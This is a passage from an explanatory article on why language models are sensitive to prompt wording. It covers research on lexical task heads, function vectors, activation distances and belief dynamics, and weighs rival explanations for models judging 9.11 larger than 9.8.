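The second comes from adding examples. Models usually do better with ten pairs than with one, and Yang and colleagues found a positive correlation between accuracy and the size of the heads' outputs in 14 of the 17 tasks. They suggest that each example is evidence about what the task is, and that the heads help the network add up that evidence. The correlation can't establish this by itself, since more examples also show the model the expected answer format and which answers are typical, and these could improve accuracy without involving the heads.

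The third is an intervention. The researchers took prompts that the model had answered wrongly and replaced the lexical task heads' outputs with scaled-up averages of those heads' outputs on prompts it had answered correctly. This fixed some of the failures, and it worked about as well in the base models.

Accuracy on the failed prompts started at zero by construction, so any disturbance could only raise it. If "pull" was narrowly behind "shove", an unrelated disturbance might have put it ahead. The changes between the lexical task heads and the output are more persuasive evidence. As the researchers strengthened the task heads, more retrieval heads had the correct answer among their top tokens, and each retrieval head added more to the correct answer's logit. There is no particular reason an unrelated disturbance would have these effects. They fit the account in which the network has the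 answer available but the failing prompt doesn't lead it to retrieve that answer.

The method is hard to use as a practical repair because the averages come from successful prompts for the same task, so whoever applies them must already know which task the user has in mind. A developer could do that for a product that only translates into French. A general chatbot's software would first have to recognise the task, which is the step that seems to fail. Users can often strengthen the signal more easily by adding a few examples or naming the kind of answer they want.

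### When another task wins

A weak signal doesn't explain why a model gives one wrong answer rather than another. Yang and colleagues noticed that some errors were correct answers to a different question. One of their product prompts was

"Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:"

The task is to name the maker of each product. Siri is Apple's voice assistant, Hwasong-6 is a North Korean missile, and the Bluesmobile is the Dodge car from the film *The Blues Brothers*. The model answered "America".

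North Korea is both the maker of the missile and the country it comes from, so the second pair fits two tasks. The first pair still rules out naming countries, since Apple isn't one. The researchers suspected that the missile had activated the model's machinery for naming a product's country. They compared prompts containing a misleading pair like this with control prompts. The controls asked about the same products after the same number of pairs, but used clear pairs such as "Gmail: Google".

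On the misleading prompts, fewer heads gave words for "company" than on the controls, and their outputs were weaker, while heads that gave words for "country" were more strongly active. Yang and colleagues describe this as a competing task that dilutes the signal of the intended one. Since a single head can give "organisation" for one prompt and "countries" for another, some of the dilution could happen within individual heads, as output that points towards countries leaves less pointing towards companies.

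They found the same pattern in a task with no facts to recall. The model sees lists of two numbers, each followed by one of the two, and must pick the right number from a new list. In the clear version, the examples are [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4, so the rule must be to choose the even number. In the ambiguous version, they are [2, 5] → 2 and [4, 3] → 4, so the rule could also be to choose the first number. The model chose the even number 94% of the time after the clear examples and 0% of the time after the ambiguous ones. The ambiguous examples also produced less head activity for the even-number rule and more activity from heads that gave "first", "starting" and "beginning".

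The drop from 94% to 0% is hardly a failure by the model, because after the ambiguous examples, "1" is as good an answer to [1, 6] as "6". The person who wrote the prompt had one rule in mind and didn't notice that the examples also fit another. The Bluesmobile error is a better example of a real mistake, because that prompt contains enough information to determine the answer.

The labels are also less certain in the number task. The heads assigned to the even-number rule produced "pair", "two" and "duo", which would describe any list of two numbers. But those heads were less active on the ambiguous prompts, which also contained lists of two numbers, so list length can't be the whole explanation.

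Yang and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory. They measured which heads were active on each kind of prompt, so their evidence is correlational. A causal test would weaken the "country" heads on the Bluesmobile prompt and see whether "Dodge" came back. Still, the explanation suggests changes a user could try. Replacing the missile with a product from an ordinary company, or writing "company" somewhere in the prompt, should help, whereas adding another state-made weapon should make the model do worse.

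### Two-step questions and computer code

Single-word tasks cover only a narrow range, so the researchers also tested three tasks with two steps. Two ask for the capital of the country where a given park or landmark is located, and the third asks for the chief executive of the company that makes a given product. The researchers identified lexical task heads separately for each step, such as "country" heads and "capital city" heads, and strengthened both sets on prompts that the model had got wrong. This recovered 12% to 50% of performance, depending on the task.

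This result is a little hard to reconcile with the Bluesmobile case, where two active tasks interfered with each other, because a two-step question requires both tasks. The model must find the country first and then that country's capital, and the words "country" and "capital" don't specify that order, so something else must. Heads of this kind could supply the two tasks, but that wouldn't explain how the network combines them. This may be one reason why half or more of the performance did not come back.

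For longer output, the researchers used the coding test of 164 problems, in which amplifying "Python" heads switched the model from JavaScript to Python. The switch could also work in the other direction. One problem asks for a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given limit. At a scaling factor of 1, the model completed the JavaScript function normally. At 6, it wrote a solution in Python, and at 10, it wrote "Python" over and over.

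Although the success rate at 6 is 90%, every line of the Python begins with two slashes, which mark a comment in JavaScript, so a computer running the file as JavaScript would skip all of it. In the reverse case, the JavaScript lines begin with Python's comment sign. The model evidently kept track of which kind of file it was in while it wrote code in the other language. The heads control an important part of what "write Python" means, but another part of the network still represented the file as JavaScript.

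The collapse at 10 probably comes from how the researchers chose the heads. They picked heads whose outputs, read as if they were final, favour the token "Python". If those outputs are multiplied by a large enough number, "Python" will outscore every other token, whatever the rest of the network adds to the residual stream. At moderate strength, the same outputs can influence later components without dominating the final result. Strengthening the heads is therefore useful only within a limited range, which anyone using the method as a repair would have to find.

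### How much of prompt sensitivity this covers

The method depends on handwritten word lists. To test how much their choices mattered, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 Mini, Grok 4.2 Beta and Claude 4.6 Sonnet write lists for the same tasks, and these led to comparable sets of heads. They also varied the number of tokens they inspected and the share of prompts a head had to match. Stricter settings gave fewer heads, so there is no single correct number of lexical task heads in a model.

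A better list can't help with information that has no corresponding word, so the logit lens would miss a head that represents the task abstractly. The researchers acknowledge that such heads may also contribute. At least one other kind of task representation exists. Function vectors are activations taken from worked examples that trigger the same task elsewhere, and the heads that produce them are largely different from the lexical task heads. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) found in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* that instructions and examples rely mostly on different function vector heads.

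All 17 tasks also have simple names, but many things people ask of a model don't, and examples can teach a model a rule that no single word describes. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies prompts that label complaints "bar" and pleasant remarks "foo". In three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, about twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence to the position of its label. When the model reaches a new sentence, about ninety heads in later layers compare its class with the stored ones and copy the label that matches. These heads do this only if some label has already appeared twice. If every label so far is new, they attend to the start of the prompt and favour no label. Changing the examples can therefore stop a model from doing the task because no label repeats, and it is hard to know what a researcher would put on a word list to find that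 cause.

For the tasks they studied, Yang and colleagues present lexical task heads as only part of the mechanism, as the range of 10% to 90% implies. Their largest model has 70 billion parameters, and they did most of the detailed work on one with 8 billion. They also do not explain what happens before the heads become active. An instruction names the task, whereas a network given only examples has to infer it, so the two kinds of prompt probably activate the shared heads by different paths. If a model fails when a prompt asks for a word's "antithesis", weak activity in the "opposite" heads could explain the wrong answer, but it would not explain why "antithesis" activates them less than "antonym" does.

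## Is there one mechanism behind prompt sensitivity, or several?

Prompt sensitivity probably has several mechanisms. Weak activity in lexical task heads, whose outputs name the task, explains some failures on reworded prompts. Other researchers have looked for the cause in separate heads for separate kinds of prompt, in the distance between two prompts' internal representations, and in how much evidence a prompt gives for one task over another. Some of these explanations are compatible, since one can describe which heads carry the task while another describes how the examples in a prompt add up as evidence for it.

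### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, introduced function vectors, the activations that carry a task from worked examples to another prompt. They extracted them from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 448 attention heads, in four steps:

1. They ran the model on many example prompts for one task, such as antonyms, and averaged each head's output at the last position.
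2. They shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the pairs no longer showed a task, and ran the model again.
3. In the shuffled run, they replaced one head's output with its average from step 1 and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose. They did this for every head and averaged the rises over all their tasks.
4. They took the ten heads with the largest average rise and added up those heads' average outputs for the task in question. The sum is the function vector.

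They then gave GPT-J a bare word with no examples and added the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for Llama 2 70B. These figures cover only questions that the models could answer after ten examples. The vector could also override the prompt's wording. Given "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", with a real word in place of x, GPT-J produced the word's antonym 2.4% of the time without the antonym vector and 52.7% of the time with it.

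Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found much the same thing by copying the whole residual stream at one position instead of picking out heads. With the copied state, the models kept 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with examples in the prompt, compared with 10% to 20% when given only the question. In one test, the researchers injected the state for giving the first item of a list into a prompt whose examples gave the last item. The model gave the first item 78% of the time.

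If models depend this heavily on one vector, a reworded prompt could fail because the network builds a weak vector or the wrong one. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that effective function vectors tend to appear only at the colons that precede answers, so a layout without those colons might disrupt them. But a weak or wrong vector can't be the only cause. When Todd and colleagues added their vectors to prompts in 20 other layouts, GPT-J's average accuracy without examples was 40.0%, compared with 57.5% in the original layout. The vectors were the same, so the difference must come from how the rest of the network handled the layout.

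### Separate heads for instructions and examples

Davidson and colleagues, in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended the method to instructions. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so they replaced it with unrelated text: random tokens, Wikipedia passages, or instructions for other tasks. They then ranked the heads by how much each restored the right answer, and compared the top 20 with the top 20 for prompts with examples.

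The two lists shared seven heads in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. Two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 heads on average, so four is well above chance. But it is far below the 73% overlap that Yang and colleagues found between lexical task heads in the same model.

The two figures measure different things. Yang and colleagues chose heads separately for each task, according to the words their outputs decode to. Davidson and colleagues chose heads by their effect on the answer, averaged over many tasks, and a head can pass one test without passing the other. The test of effect also differs between the two prompt styles, and a head that helps the model recover from wrong examples may not be one that makes up for a missing instruction. Counting only the top 20 heads on each list also exaggerates the separation, since a head ranked 15th on one and 25th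 on the other counts as unshared. This matters most for instructions, whose effects Davidson and colleagues found to be spread more thinly over many heads.

Both results could be correct if the network recognises the task by partly separate routes and then represents it in a common form. Davidson and colleagues found that the few shared heads tended to be in later layers, where their outputs for instructions and examples were also more alike. When Hendel and colleagues applied the logit lens to their vector for capital cities, its top tokens included "capital" and "cities", similar to those of lexical task heads.

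Separate routes for instructions and examples would explain why adding examples to an instruction helps. If the network handles the word "antithesis" badly, it could still work out the task from the example pairs. In most models, Davidson and colleagues did get higher accuracy by adding both kinds of function vector than by adding either one alone. But for some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit came from intervening more strongly. They also acknowledge that their method may have missed a common representation.

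### The distance between two prompts

In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) argue that prompts with the same meaning end up far apart in activation space, which allows the model to answer them differently. Their explanation doesn't involve any particular attention heads.

Take two such prompts, and let h₀ and h₁ be their residual-stream vectors at the last position in some layer, with Δh = h₁ − h₀. Let g be the gradient, a list of how fast the log-probability of an answer y changes as each number in h₀ changes. If the change is close to a straight line, then

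log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀) ≈ g · Δh

The product on the right equals ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖ × cos θ, where the bars mean length and θ is the angle between the two vectors. Since a cosine is never above 1 or below −1,

|log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖

up to the error in the straight-line approximation. The change in log-probability can be no larger than the gradient's length times the distance between the prompts.

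Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers per position and g = (0.03, 0.04), which has length 0.05. One rewording shifts the state by (−30, −40), a distance of 50, so the bound is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. The estimated change is −0.9 − 1.6 = −2.5, as large as the bound allows, and an answer with a probability of 60% drops to about 5%. Another rewording shifts the state by (40, −30), which gives the same distance and bound, but the estimated change is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, so a large distance makes a large change in the answer possible but not certain.

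Liu and Chu measured the distance and the gradient in 11 models of up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates for multiple-choice questions. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the bound from rising. By contrast, in an image classifier they trained, pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together through most of the network.

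That comparison is weaker than it looks. For the images, they first scaled every vector to length one, so no distance could exceed 2. A distance of 70 can only come from unscaled vectors, and residual-stream vectors usually get longer with depth because every layer adds to them. The vectors for two prompts can therefore move apart while the angle between them stays the same. The templates also end differently, which explains part of the difference in the answer's probability. Some end with "Answer:", while others stop after the last option, where a letter is a less natural continuation.

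To test whether distance is a cause, Liu and Chu overwrote one prompt's state with the other's partway through the network, which sets the distance at that layer to zero. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log-probability on ARC-Challenge was 2.49 (a factor of about 12 in probability) before the change. It fell to 1.66 when they overwrote the state a quarter of the way through, 1.06 at halfway, and 0.73 at three quarters. The other models showed the same pattern.

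These results confirm that the state carries the difference between the prompts, but they do not isolate the effect of distance, because overwriting replaces everything in the state, including whatever the lexical task heads wrote there. Overwriting the state at the last layer would make the outputs of any two prompts identical, even on unrelated subjects, so the effect is expected to grow with depth. The remaining 0.73 must come from earlier positions, which later layers still read.

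The account does help predict which changes are riskiest. Typos generally moved the state furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, and then paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues likewise found that typos and other word-level changes reduced the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 more than paraphrases did. Liu and Chu also report that, within each model family, models with larger bounds are more prompt-sensitive, but each family had only two or three models.

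### Many kinds of rewording, one pattern of failure

In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for what failures have in common across six kinds of rewording, such as adding a red herring or restructuring the sentence. They tested two larger models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B, on 500 MMLU questions. Qwen answered 399 of the original questions correctly, but failed on 8% of the rewritten versions of those questions.

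They tracked how the difference between the original and rewritten prompts changes as it passes through a few layers. If δₐ is the difference in the residual stream on entering those layers and δ_b the difference on leaving, then

δ_b = (1 + q) δₐ + r

where q says how much the original difference has grown or shrunk, and r is a new part at right angles to it. For example, a difference of length 10 with q = 0.2 becomes 12 along its old direction. If r has length 5, the total is √(12² + 5²) = 13, and the difference has grown by a factor of 1.3, which Hu and colleagues call the gain.

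They predicted failures from the right answer's lead over the best wrong one on the original question, the size of the incoming difference, and the gain. They fitted the predictor on five kinds of rewording and tested it on different questions reworded in the sixth way. A randomly chosen failure received a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success 95.3% of the time for Qwen and 91.0% for Gemma, compared with 50% for guessing.

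Much of this comes from the lead alone, which gives 86.9% for Qwen without any information about the rewording. If the model only just gets a question right, any kind of change can easily make it fail. On a different set of questions about logical reasoning, the three numbers did slightly worse than the lead alone (92.6% against 95.6%), although only 15 rewritten questions failed. In the original data, an AI-assisted check of 600 pairs rejected three of the six kinds of rewording because they changed the task, but the predictor did about equally well on the pairs that passed.

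Hu and colleagues also tested the linear approximation that Liu and Chu's bound depends on. They used the gradient halfway through Qwen and kept the direction of the difference, which the bound discards. The approximation ranked failures correctly 68.3% of the time, worse than a prediction that ignored the rewording. Gradients taken near the end of the network did much better, so the poor result halfway through doesn't apply to gradients in general.

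Two further experiments count against distance as the main cause:

- In Qwen, they took 44 questions with one failed and one successful rewording, and gave the failed run the direction of r from the successful one. All the lengths stayed the same. This corrected 33 of the 44 answers, or 75%, compared with about 39% for random directions.
- In Gemma, they compared pairs of edits that brought the rewritten prompt's state equally close to the original's. One edit in each pair reduced the distance in later layers more than twice as much, on average, as the other. Yet in 96 trials of each edit, spread over 24 failures, it corrected the answer three times and the other did so five times.

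The three-number predictor works on all six kinds of rewording, but Hu and colleagues warn that this does not prove that the same circuit fails each time. Whenever a model fails a multiple-choice question, the right answer must have lost its lead, whichever heads or neurons are responsible. Their later results also suggest that the details of the failures vary. They put the options of the logic questions in four orders and found 32 rewritten questions that made Qwen fail in at least one order. Of these, 28 made it fail in exactly one order and none in all four. If one part of the network processed the rewritten text incorrectly, Qwen should usually still fail when the options are reordered.

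### Examples as evidence

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe a model's behaviour as Bayesian inference about what the prompt calls for. The model starts with prior odds on a pattern of behaviour, and each example adds evidence. Their formula is

log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + am

Here b is the log of the prior odds, N is the number of examples, and γ is the weight of the evidence. The exponent makes each new example count for less than the one before. In the last term, m is the steering strength and a is the model's sensitivity to steering. Log odds of zero mean a probability of 50%.

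They varied the number of examples and the steering, but not the wording. A natural extension is that wording changes the prior. With invented values of γ = 1 and α = 0.5, a wording with b = −6 and a better one with b = −4 would give these probabilities of doing the intended task:

| Examples | Wording with b = −6 | Wording with b = −4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 5% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% |
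| 100 | 98% | over 99% |

The better wording adds 2 to the log odds in every row. This barely changes the probability at the top and bottom of the table but raises it by nearly 40 points in the middle. On this account, a trivial change of wording has a large effect when the model is close to undecided about the task.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that someone with a certain personality, such as a narcissist, would give. They fitted the four constants to the model's average behaviour, then predicted its behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit. The predicted probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual ones. The formula also predicted how many examples it would take for the new personality to become dominant, with a correlation of 0.97.

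The formula doesn't identify which components produce the S-shaped curve, because anything that adds steadily to one answer's logit will produce a similar curve once the softmax turns logits into probabilities. If the evidence builds up in lexical task heads, as Yang and colleagues suggest, the two accounts describe the same process. The formula also fits averages better than individual responses, and so far it covers only a choice between two patterns. Real prompts may call up more than two. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) argues that models can learn several tasks from one prompt and carry them out in parallel.

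### An experiment to tell them apart

A researcher could write fifty wordings of the antonym task that all end in the same few tokens, and run Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each with the same set of words. For each word, she would pair a wording that works with one that fails. Starting from the failing run, she would make four changes, each with a control of equal size:

1. Replace the lexical task heads' outputs with their averages from successful example prompts. If shared heads are the bottleneck, this should repair failures on instructions too, including wordings she had set aside.
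2. Add a function vector at layer 11, but hold the lexical task heads at their outputs from the failing run. If the vector still repairs the answer, it works by a separate route. If the repair disappears, the vector was working through those heads.
3. Move the state towards that of the successful prompt with two edits that leave it equally close but differ in direction, as Hu and colleagues did in Gemma. If distance is what matters, both should work equally well.
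4. Add 1, 4, 16 and 64 examples to each wording and plot the log odds of the right answer. If wording only changes the prior, the curves for different wordings should be parallel. Curves that converge or cross would mean that wording also changes how the model uses the examples.

The fourth test could also settle what a function vector does. Bigelow and colleagues treat steering as a change in the prior, whereas *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that an injected task vector acts like a single representative example. With the constants used in the table, the first example adds 1 to the log odds and the 37th adds only 0.08. If the vector changes the prior, it should therefore help as much after 36 examples as after none, but if it acts like an extra example, it should make almost no difference by then.

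She would have to repeat all this for other tasks, because the effect of lexical task heads varies widely across tasks. The antonym failures and the capital-city failures may have different causes even within one model.

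## Why did models say that 9.11 is larger than 9.8?

A single error can also have several proposed explanations, each with evidence from inside the network. In July 2024, the researcher Bill Yuchen Lin and the prompt engineer Riley Goodside pointed out that chatbots compared decimals badly. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a model from Mistral all answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9, according to The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024). Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made the same mistake with 9.11 and 9.8, and because its weights are public, researchers could examine its internals for the cause. One study linked the error to neurons that respond to Bible verses, and another to the even-numbered attention heads in layer 10. Other people blamed the way software splits numbers into tokens, or noted that version 9.11 of a program does come after version 9.8.

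Newer models get the plain question right. In Opper's poll *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all answered correctly. Four slightly older models also answered correctly in Opper's Japanese poll about 9.8 and 9.11, *「9.8は9.11より小さい」は正しいですか?*. But each model answered only once, and the question is so famous that the models have probably seen it in training. Claude Fable 5 mentioned version numbers as the source of the usual mistake. Longer decimals are a better test. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) compared GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on decimals of increasing length, and Claude stayed above 90% accuracy for much longer numbers than the other two.

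### Neurons for Bible verses

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, released a tool called Monitor in October 2024 for examining the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons, too many for a person to inspect, so Transluce had small language models write a description of what activates each one. Monitor picks out the neurons that seem relevant to a given reply and groups them by description. The abstract of Steinhardt's 2024 talk, *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, lists the 9.11 versus 9.8 error among the puzzles Transluce used Monitor on.

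Monitor can rank neurons by activation or by attribution, an estimate of how much a neuron contributes to a particular output. In its simplest form,

attribution = a × (∂m/∂a)

where a is the neuron's activation and m is the output of interest. Both possible answers start with "9" and ".", so m could be the logit of "11" minus the logit of "8" once the reply has reached "9.". Suppose a neuron for sports results has an activation of 6, but m rises by only 0.01 for each unit of activation. Its attribution is 0.06. A Bible neuron with an activation of 1.5 and a slope of 0.4 has an attribution of 0.6, ten times as much, although it is far less active.

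For the question about 9.8 and 9.11, the suspicious groups included neurons for the September 11 attacks and for Bible verses. Both could plausibly lead to the wrong answer, since September 11 comes after September 8, and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8.

Transluce's *Monitor: An AI-Driven Observability Interface* (2024) then tested the idea on 1,280 comparisons. Llama got 55% of them right, only a little better than guessing. Switching off 500 Bible-verse neurons, about 0.1% of the total, raised its accuracy to 76% and eliminated nearly half the errors. Switching off other suspected neurons as well added at most three percentage points, and switching off randomly chosen neurons did not give a comparable gain.

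That is good evidence that these neurons contribute to the error, but it is less clear that they do so because they represent Bible verses. Transluce raised three doubts itself:

- The model may be distracted by having too many concepts active at once, in which case removing any busy group of neurons might help.
- Many neurons have several roles, and the 500 may affect the answer through a role that their descriptions leave out.
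- The intervention may be overfitted to this kind of question.

The random controls only partly address the worry about distraction. Most neurons are barely active on any given prompt, so switching off 500 random ones removes little activity. A fairer control would switch off 500 neurons that are just as active as the Bible ones but have unrelated descriptions.

A user's comment under *Introducing Transluce*, the lab's founding letter, describes a similar fix. Llama had answered that "berry" contains zero rs. Monitor showed that neurons related to currency and Indian cities were active, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the user suppressed those neurons, the model correctly counted two. Distraction seems a better explanation here than a misleading order, since rupees have no order that could affect a count, but this evidence comes from only one question.

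How researchers switch a neuron off also matters. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later Transluce study of the same family of models, notes that setting neurons to zero can put the network in a state it never reaches in normal use. Its main tests set neurons to their average activation instead. With that method, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of Llama's behaviour in choosing between singular and plural verbs. The Bible-verse test would be worth repeating this way.

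### Even-numbered heads

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, started from the fact that the error depends on the prompt's layout. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly when the question was followed by "Answer:", but wrongly when the question came between "Q:" and "A:". It also usually or always answered wrongly when the question was in the model's official chat format.

Sandoval copied activations from the successful run into the failing "Q:" run. Copying whole layers in the second half of the network produced strings of slashes and bits of code. Copying only the output of layer 10's attention heads produced the right answer, while copying the attention output of layer 9 or 11 did not. Layer 10 has 32 heads, and copying any eight of the 16 even-numbered ones was enough. Copying only seven of them never worked, and neither did copying any number of odd-numbered heads. Copying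 from the failing run into the successful one caused the error.

If this held up, it would be a remarkably exact repair, but a fault in the test code seems more likely. The heads' numbers are just labels. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, and although groups of four neighbouring heads share some weights in this model, swapping even and odd heads within a group would not change the model's output. There is therefore no reason for training to sort heads into even and odd. If exactly half of the 32 heads had some property by chance, the odds of their being the 16 even ones would be about one in 600 million.

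The reported tests are also inconsistent. Sandoval describes trying every combination of one to 16 heads, even and odd separately, 50 times each. This would take more than 6.5 million replies, but the paper reports "more than 3,000" trials and a total computing time of four to five hours. The main result rests on 1,000 runs of the same prompt at temperature zero, one at a time. Such runs should all be identical, so they amount to one observation, and the confidence interval of 99.7% to 100% only measures how reliably the computer reproduces the same output. An appendix even lists the "Q:" layout as the one that always succeeds.

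At layer 25, the logit lens shows a much higher probability for the token "9" in the successful run than in the failing one. Sandoval interprets this as the model committing to 9.8, but 9.11 also begins with "9". The difference shows that the successful run is about to write a number and that the failing run, whose top token is "both", may not be.

Sandoval tried the repair on only five pairs of numbers:

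| Pair | Question followed by "Answer:" | "Q:" and "A:" | After copying layer 10 attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | right | wrong | right |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | right | right | not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | right | right | not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | right | right | not needed |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | unclear | wrong | wrong |

The paper gives a success rate of 80%, but only two pairs needed repair and the method worked on one of them. The explanation also doesn't easily account for the pair 8.7 and 8.12, which has the same form as 9.8 and 9.11 but which the model gets right in the layout that is supposed to disable numerical comparison. The effect of copying the attention output may be specific to 9.8 and 9.11.

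Sandoval also used Monitor to choose eight neurons that were more active in the chat format than in the successful layout. These neurons were barely active on an unrelated question, "Who is Nicholas Carlini?" Moving their activations towards their values in the successful run did not correct the answer. This doesn't contradict Transluce's result, because eight neurons are far fewer than 500, and most of the eight had nearly the same activation in both layouts.

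### Tokens

Llama 3 has a token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so 9.11 is split into "9", "." and "11", and 9.8 into "9", "." and "8". The usual explanation of the error, given in Ni's survey, is that the model compares the last tokens, and 11 is larger than 8.

Models are known to use such shortcuts. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) looked at pairs such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. A rough combination of two cues (the difference between the bare numbers and the difference in unit size) fitted the models' choices better than exact conversion did. The models made more mistakes when the two lengths were close.

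But a model that processes "11" as one token still has access to its digits. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) used probes, which are small models trained to read information from activations, to recover all the digits of a number. The probes succeeded about 91% of the time for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B, which has a separate token for each digit. When Levy and Geva altered the part of Llama's activations that represents one digit, the model output exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time and came close about half the time. Llama therefore has the information it needs to compare 9.11 and 9.8 digit by digit.

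Llama may align the digits incorrectly. To compare 8 and 11 as whole numbers, we align their last digits, so 8 lines up with the second 1, and the first 1 is worth ten. After a decimal point, we align the first digits instead, so 8 lines up with the first 1. A network that applied the whole-number rule after the decimal point would judge 9.11 to be larger than 9.8. Levy and Geva studied only whole numbers, so nobody has shown that Llama does this.

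If the error comes from reading "11" as a single token, models that read one digit at a time should make it much less often. The evidence on this is poor. A Mistral model was among those that failed in July 2024, but The Star does not name the version. Sandoval lists an 80% error rate for a small Gemma model, which also reads digits separately. However, the same table contains rates such as 5% and 95%, which are impossible with the ten runs per model that the paper describes.

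Tokenisation also can't explain why the layout of the prompt matters, because the numbers are split into the same tokens whether the question ends with "Answer:" or "A:". Tokenisation doesn't explain why Llama got 8.7 and 8.12 right either. Sandoval attributes the failed repair on 10.9 and 10.11 to different tokenisation, but "10" is a single token in Llama, just as "9" is.

The tokens a model writes may matter more than the ones it reads. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained small networks to add three-digit numbers, separately varying whether the networks read and wrote whole numbers or single digits. How quickly and reliably the networks learned depended mainly on the output format. A network that writes single digits has to work out only one digit at a time, whereas one that writes "578" as a single token has to get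 all three right at once. In the decimal question, Llama has to choose between "8" and "11" after writing "9.", while a digit-by-digit model chooses between "8" and "1". Asking the model to answer "first" or "second" would remove this difference without changing how it reads the numbers.

### Version numbers, verses and dates

The question is also ambiguous. Liang (2025), in *9.9 vs 9.11*, points out that 9.11 comes after 9.9 in software versions, numbered chapters and Bible verses. A model trained on a lot of text about software might reasonably order the numbers that way unless the prompt rules this out.

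Some evidence for this comes from users. TechNode's *Large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024) reported that ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot Kimi both gave the wrong answer at first, but corrected it when people added "in terms of numerical value". A year later, Liang found the opposite error. All the models he tested got the plain question right, but when he asked which *version* was bigger, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose 9.9 and justified it with decimals. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 9.11 but also explained it as though the numbers were decimals. These models had apparently become more likely to treat the question as mathematical, which fixed the original error but caused a new one with version numbers.

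The account also fits the competing tasks that Yang and colleagues found. In one case, a North Korean missile in the examples led Llama to name a product's country instead of its maker.

Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) show in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* that context can change how a model treats the same digits. They asked six models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to rate how similar pairs of whole numbers were. The ratings reflected both the difference in value and the number of character changes needed to turn one number into the other. The character measure alone explained 21% of the variation. This rose to 31% when the prompt marked the numbers as text and fell to 16% when it marked them as integers. Tokenisation cannot have caused the change, since every number was a single token. Marking the numbers as integers reduced the unwanted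 influence of their characters but did not remove it.

The version-number explanation fits less well when the numbers are negative. *Exposing Numeracy Gaps* (2025) includes a reply in which GPT-4o says that −9.8 is greater than −9.11 because −9.8 is closer to zero. The negative number closer to zero is indeed greater, so the model must still have put 9.11 above 9.8. Software versions, verses and dates are never negative, so the minus signs should have made it obvious that these were ordinary numbers. This is a single reply, but it suggests that the wrong order can persist even without the context that might have produced it.

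### Rivals or parts of one story?

Most of these explanations are compatible. Tokenization could give the model 11 as a whole number, and the context could determine whether the model compares it as one. Neurons that respond to Bible verses and dates could carry that context, and attention heads could pass on more or less of it depending on the prompt's layout. But nobody has shown that the heads in layer 10 influence the Bible neurons, or that the Bible neurons change how the model compares "11" with "8".

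Some popular remedies, such as writing 9.80 instead of 9.8, can't distinguish between the explanations. That change should help whether the model compares last tokens or treats the numbers as versions, because 80 is larger than 11 either way. A useful experiment has to change one thing at a time. With an open model, a researcher can change only the tokenization by feeding in "11" as two tokens, "1" and "1". *Tokenization counts (2024)* used a related trick for addition, inserting separators to control how GPT models grouped digits. The choice of separator hardly affected the result, so the grouping itself was probably responsible.

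The explanations predict different results for four changes:

| Change | Comparing last tokens | Treating the numbers as versions, verses or dates | Distraction by active concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed in "11" as "1" and "1" | fewer errors | little change | little change |
| Add "as decimal numbers" | little change | fewer errors | little change |
| Switch off neurons for verses and dates | little change | fewer errors | fewer errors |
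| Switch off equally active neurons for gravity (9.8 m/s²) | little change | little change | fewer errors |

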